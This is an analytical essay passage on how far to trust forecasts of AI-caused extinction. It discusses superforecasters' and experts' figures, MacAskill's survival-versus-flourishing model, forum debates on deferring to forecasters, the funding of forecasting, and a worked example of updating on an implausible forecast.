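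The panel's experts thought a catastrophe caused by AI was less likely than the tournament's experts had. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that they put the chance of one by 2050 at 2%, compared with 5% for the AI experts in 2022. For 2100, the panel gave 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. Even the median for rapid progress is below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave without assuming any particular rate of progress.

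The difference seems more likely to come from a change in who was asked than from AI experts becoming less worried since 2022. The panel includes economists, policy researchers and people from industry as well as AI scientists, while the tournament had about 30 AI experts, many of whom may have come from circles where worry about AI was common. Forum readers had suspected this in 2023. It weakens the case that the tournament's 12%, and probably its 3%, reflects what experts in general believe. The benchmark results also weaken the case that superforecasters are better judges of AI.

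## Disputes in 2025 and 2026 over using the figures in decisions

While the first scores were coming in, people were arguing about whether to set priorities by the tournament's figures. Dickens, who kept his own estimate of 50% after reading the experts' 3%, would have liked to use them. He especially wanted a trustworthy forecast for risks other than AI, because he says he knows almost nothing about synthetic biology or nuclear winter.

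Dickens's general reasons for setting the tournament aside were about distant and unlikely events. Luke Muehlhauser's literature review had found no good data on how well people forecast over long ranges, and the blogger niplav had found that Metaculus forecasts get less accurate as the outcome gets further away. But in his footnotes Dickens says that superintelligent AI will probably arrive soon and that extinction from it isn't unlikely. If he is right, research on distant, unlikely events gives him little reason to discount the AI forecasts. The remaining reasons would then be his view that the forecasters' number is wrong and McCluskey's account of how poor the debate was.

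Dickens thought the alternatives were no better. Metaculus gave a 0.3% chance of human extinction before 2100, while another set of its questions implied a 3.66% or 12.16% chance (depending on how the site combined its users' forecasts) that the population would fall by more than 95%. He called these forecasts contradictory, but a reader replied that they answered different questions. By then the figures were 0.5% and about 3.5%, which are consistent and together imply that a disaster that kills 95% of people has a one in seven chance of killing the rest.

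His objection to a 2023 survey of AI researchers is stronger. The median answer was 5% for the chance that AI advances cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 10% for the chance that people's inability to control AI causes it. The second is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely. In 2024, a forum reader had preferred this survey's mean of 16.2% to the tournament's figures.

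Dickens then gave his own estimates, which he described as poorly thought out. They include 50% for AI, 1% for an engineered pandemic and 0.3% for nuclear war. He has thought a lot about AI, so it's reasonable for him to prefer his own number there, but the case for doing so on nuclear war seems weaker. The superforecasters' median for extinction from nuclear war was 0.074%, about a quarter of his figure, although his also covers a permanent collapse. Their forecast may be unreliable, but someone who knows little about the subject could only replace it with a guess.

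Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, replied that people with very low estimates may disagree with the frame, but he didn't elaborate. Someone could follow every step of the argument from a badly designed superintelligence to human extinction and still reject its starting assumption of a machine that can do almost anything. The sceptics in the institute's 2023 study hardly changed their estimates, which fits this explanation better than Dickens's suspicion that such people don't understand the problem.

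Sempere added that people interested in existential risk are more likely to take part in forecasts of it. If this raised the published estimates, correcting for it would lower them, moving them further from Dickens's 50%.

### MacAskill's case for looking beyond survival

Three weeks after Dickens's essay, the philosopher William MacAskill did use one of the tournament's figures. MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, argued that people who care about the long-term future may be putting too much effort into ensuring humanity survives and too little into making the future good. As evidence that survival is already fairly likely, he cited the superforecasters' 1% for extinction this century, a 4% forecast from Metaculus and Toby Ord's 16% for all existential risks.

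MacAskill needed the risk from all causes, so 1% was the right superforecaster figure to use, but he left out the experts' 6%. Both figures cover only extinction, whereas he also counts a takeover by a worthless AI as a failure to survive, even if it leaves people alive.

His model multiplies the chance of surviving, *S*, by the value of the future if humanity survives, *F*, measured as a fraction of the best achievable future. In his example, *S* is 80% and *F* is 10%, so the expected value is 0.08. Removing all the risk would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Leaving the risk unchanged and making the future as good as possible would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. In general, the second gain is *S*(1 − *F*) divided by *F*(1 − *S*) times the first. The table keeps *F* at 10% and varies the risk.

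| Chance of not surviving the century | Source of the figure | Gain from a better future divided by gain from removing the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Superforecasters, extinction from any cause | 891 |
| 6% | Tournament experts, extinction from any cause | 141 |
| 16% | Ord | 47 |
| 20% | MacAskill's example | 36 |
| 50% | Dickens, AI alone | 9 |
| 90% | Break-even point | 1 |

Seth Herd, who works on alignment, objected that nobody who examines the problem in detail can put the risk of disaster below 10%, and that the forecasters MacAskill cited had spent far too little time on it. MacAskill replied in the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* that he hadn't meant to put much weight on the superforecasters' estimates. He thought the risk was a little below 20%, and this part of his argument required only that it be below 90%. In his longer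 essay, *Introducing Better Futures*, he likewise says that a survival chance above 80% is close to his own view.

The table supports him on the size of the two problems. But he also says his case is most likely to fail on tractability (how much progress people can make), and there the choice between the superforecasters' and the experts' figures can matter. Suppose a donation would remove 300 times as large a share of the survival problem as of the flourishing problem. With the superforecasters' 1%, the flourishing problem is 891 times as large, which is more than 300, so the donor should still give to flourishing. The experts' 6% lowers that ratio to 141, so the donor should give to survival instead.

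Another LessWrong reader complained that the evidence was old, since Ord's estimate dated from 2020 and the superforecasters' from 2022. This reader would have started with the forecaster Eli Lifland's estimate or with the surveys of AI researchers, including the one Dickens had just criticised.

### How far professional forecasters trust superforecasters about 2100

Herd also claimed that the more seriously people think about alignment, the more pessimistic they become. A user called Arepo asked for evidence and pointed out that people who look into the arguments and reject them have less reason to publicise their views. Herd admitted that he had no good citation, only an impression from reading many opinions and surveys. In the institute's 2023 study, long discussion did not make people more pessimistic.

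Arepo then argued more broadly that superforecasters seem to beat specialists in every field, even those who have spent their careers on a question. Will Aldred, who had worked full-time in forecasting, replied that Arepo had far more faith in superforecasters' long-range predictions than most people in the profession do. Aldred was giving his impression of his colleagues, not survey results, but he recommended Dickens's essay and quoted a list of reasons from Sempere.

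Forecasters can't practise on questions about 2100, because they never find out how they did. They may also learn habits from short-term questions that make them worse at long-term ones. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is a useful rule for the next six months but may be a bad one for the next 75 years. Sempere thought forecasters might have adapted to a period when technology was advancing fairly slowly, and the results on the AI questions that the institute scored a month later made that more plausible.

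Aldred also quoted Lifland's ranking of whom to defer to on AI risk. Lifland's first choice was people with great judgment who had spent a long time forecasting AI risk, such as Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith. He put Samotsvety, his own group, second and superforecasters third. He was unsure where to rank AI experts with good judgment who hadn't spent long on such forecasts, and thought they could be anywhere from second to fourth.

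This lets a reader respect forecasting skill and still hold an estimate far above both of the tournament's medians. Samotsvety put the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100 at 25%, which is 66 times the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction, although a takeover needn't kill everyone. But Carlsmith, one of Lifland's first choices, had published an estimate of 5% by 2070. Lifland's list also depends on knowing who has great judgment, and readers who disagree about AI will probably disagree about that too. He acknowledged that he might be biased towards Samotsvety.

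Arepo conceded that Aldred might be right about forecasting, but thought that someone who correctly bets on 2% events should soon do better than someone who always bets against them. But as with Hana and Ivo, the better forecaster could easily be behind after 20 or 30 questions. Lifland said that nobody had established that superforecasters systematically beat experts.

David Mathers, the superforecaster who had worked on the tournament, thought the community most worried about AI was better informed about the risk than superforecasters were. But he also thought it was close-knit and felt superior to outsiders, and that believing in a high risk was part of its identity, which doesn't usually help people weigh evidence fairly. His own views had recently moved towards the community's, though he was still far from 50%.

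### The 2026 argument about paying for forecasts

In 2026 the dispute moved from the figures to the institute that had produced them. The forum post *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* estimated that donors linked to effective altruism had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and argued that the spending had produced little. The author, whom commenters addressed as Marcus, had been the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had recently closed its forecasting fund, which had granted $15.9 million in 2025.

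Josh Rosenberg replied that the institute's work had informed AI companies' scaling policies, which set out the safeguards they need as their models become more capable. He said the institute had also advised senior US national security officials, but that he couldn't share most of the details.

One critic wrote that the institute's advice had plausibly made the companies' policies worse, because superforecasters get the wrong answer on existential risk whether or not their procedures are reasonable. As evidence, the critic cited the superforecasters' 1% chance of AI extinction in the tournament, calling it "ludicrous" and no basis for decisions.

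The critic had quoted the median for extinction from all causes, a common mistake. The AI figure was 0.38%, which the critic would presumably have found even more ludicrous. The mistake suggests that the critic hadn't looked very closely at the forecast before rejecting it, though it doesn't show that the superforecasters were right.

Rosenberg answered that the institute's work in this area had mostly been about how AI could help people carry out biological attacks and cyberattacks, and which safeguards would work. Superforecasters and experts had mostly agreed on those subjects so far. On his account, the companies weren't relying on the 0.38% figure.

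That answers the complaint about the extinction figure well, but the critic could have made a stronger complaint. If superforecasters underestimate what AI can do, they may also underestimate how much it would help someone make a weapon. The experts' agreement is only mildly reassuring, since they underestimated AI on the benchmarks too. Rosenberg had himself written that he was "underwhelmed" by both groups' accuracy on AI capabilities. He made an exception for studies of "uplift", which measure how much access to AI improves people's performance at a task. Those studies are more relevant to weapons than a mathematics benchmark is.

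The best-documented decision that the tournament influenced was Coefficient Giving's call for proposals for better AI benchmarks, which Rosenberg says the tournament partly inspired. Participants had predicted that AI would soon reach top scores on most existing tests, and their disagreements about AI's impact didn't depend on those scores. The decision didn't involve the extinction figures, so the funder didn't have to judge whether 0.38% or 3% was closer to the truth.

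Rosenberg also listed official and research publications that cite the institute's work, including the International AI Safety Report, the AI Index and reports from RAND. He didn't say any of them had adopted either group's figure for AI extinction. MacAskill had adopted the superforecasters' figure for extinction from all causes, and he gave it little weight when readers challenged him.

Rosenberg also did not tell decision-makers which group to believe. He wrote that the institute's research would be much more helpful if it identified experts whom people should trust, and that the institute was trying to find the best AI forecasters in its regular panel. He was surprised that few of the experts it surveyed expected the enormous changes that AI company leaders and safety researchers talk about. Having so few made it hard to test that view against predictions of more gradual change, so he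 planned to recruit more people who held it.

Another commenter doubted that a list of the best forecasters would settle the matter. Deferring to people because they did well on past questions assumes that those questions are the right test, and the commenter found the usual assumptions about this very questionable. For AI extinction, someone would have to decide whether accurate forecasts about benchmarks should count for more than accurate forecasts about wars.

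### Rejecting forecasters because of their answer

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues against using any number of this kind, but the critic rejected this one for being too low. People commonly reject a number because its value is implausible, and they are often right to. If a bathroom scale shows that an adult weighs 20 kilograms, they can tell it is broken without taking it apart.

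The difficulty arises when the person is less sure of the answer than of their own weight. Suppose Jana thinks the risk of extinction from AI is either about 30% or about 0.4%, and she is 90% sure it's the higher figure. She also thinks there is an 80% chance that superforecasters are reliable on this subject, in which case they will report the right figure. If they aren't reliable, they will say 0.4% regardless.

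The superforecasters say 0.4%. In 100 such situations, the lower figure is right in 10, and the superforecasters report it in all 10. The higher figure is right in the other 90, but in 18 of those the superforecasters are unreliable and still say 0.4%. So Jana is in one of 28 situations. The higher figure is right in 18 of them (64%), and the superforecasters are reliable in only 8 (29%).

| Jana's confidence in the higher figure, before | After | Her trust in the superforecasters, before | After |
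|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 80% | 67% |
| 90% | 64% | 80% | 29% |
| 99% | 95% | 80% | 4% |
| 100% | 100% | 80% | 0% |

Jana is right to trust the superforecasters much less because of their answer. But the same calculation should also make her less sure of her own answer, and her overall estimate of the risk falls from 27% to 19%. The last row is the only one where she learns nothing about AI. In that row, no low forecast could change her mind, however carefully people had made it. The critic comes close to this position by dismissing the superforecasters' answer whether or not they reached it reasonably.

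A sceptic who is certain that the risk is negligible could dismiss the experts' 3% in the same way. A commenter on *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* made a similar point about motives, and argued that experts on existential risk may gain from exaggerating it but AI developers gain from playing it down, and that the same could be said of nuclear war or climate change. Because the accusation can be made against anyone, it doesn't help a reader choose between the groups.

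Rejecting a group's forecasts requires evidence that doesn't depend on already knowing the risk. Dickens had such evidence against the survey of AI researchers, because its 5% and 10% figures are clearly the wrong way round. Dogiv had it against the tournament participants who thought an event was more likely by 2030 than by 2050. The missed AI benchmarks also qualify, though they bear more on the speed of AI than on its danger.

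A reader of *Are very low p(doom) estimates epistemically justifiable?* who admitted to being biased about AI made a similar argument, finding it highly suspicious that superforecasters gave low figures for every kind of existential risk. That would be a good reason to distrust their forecasts if some of the other risks were clearly high, but nobody has shown that they are. The superforecasters also gave a 9% chance that some catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, so they don't seem to dismiss disasters in general.
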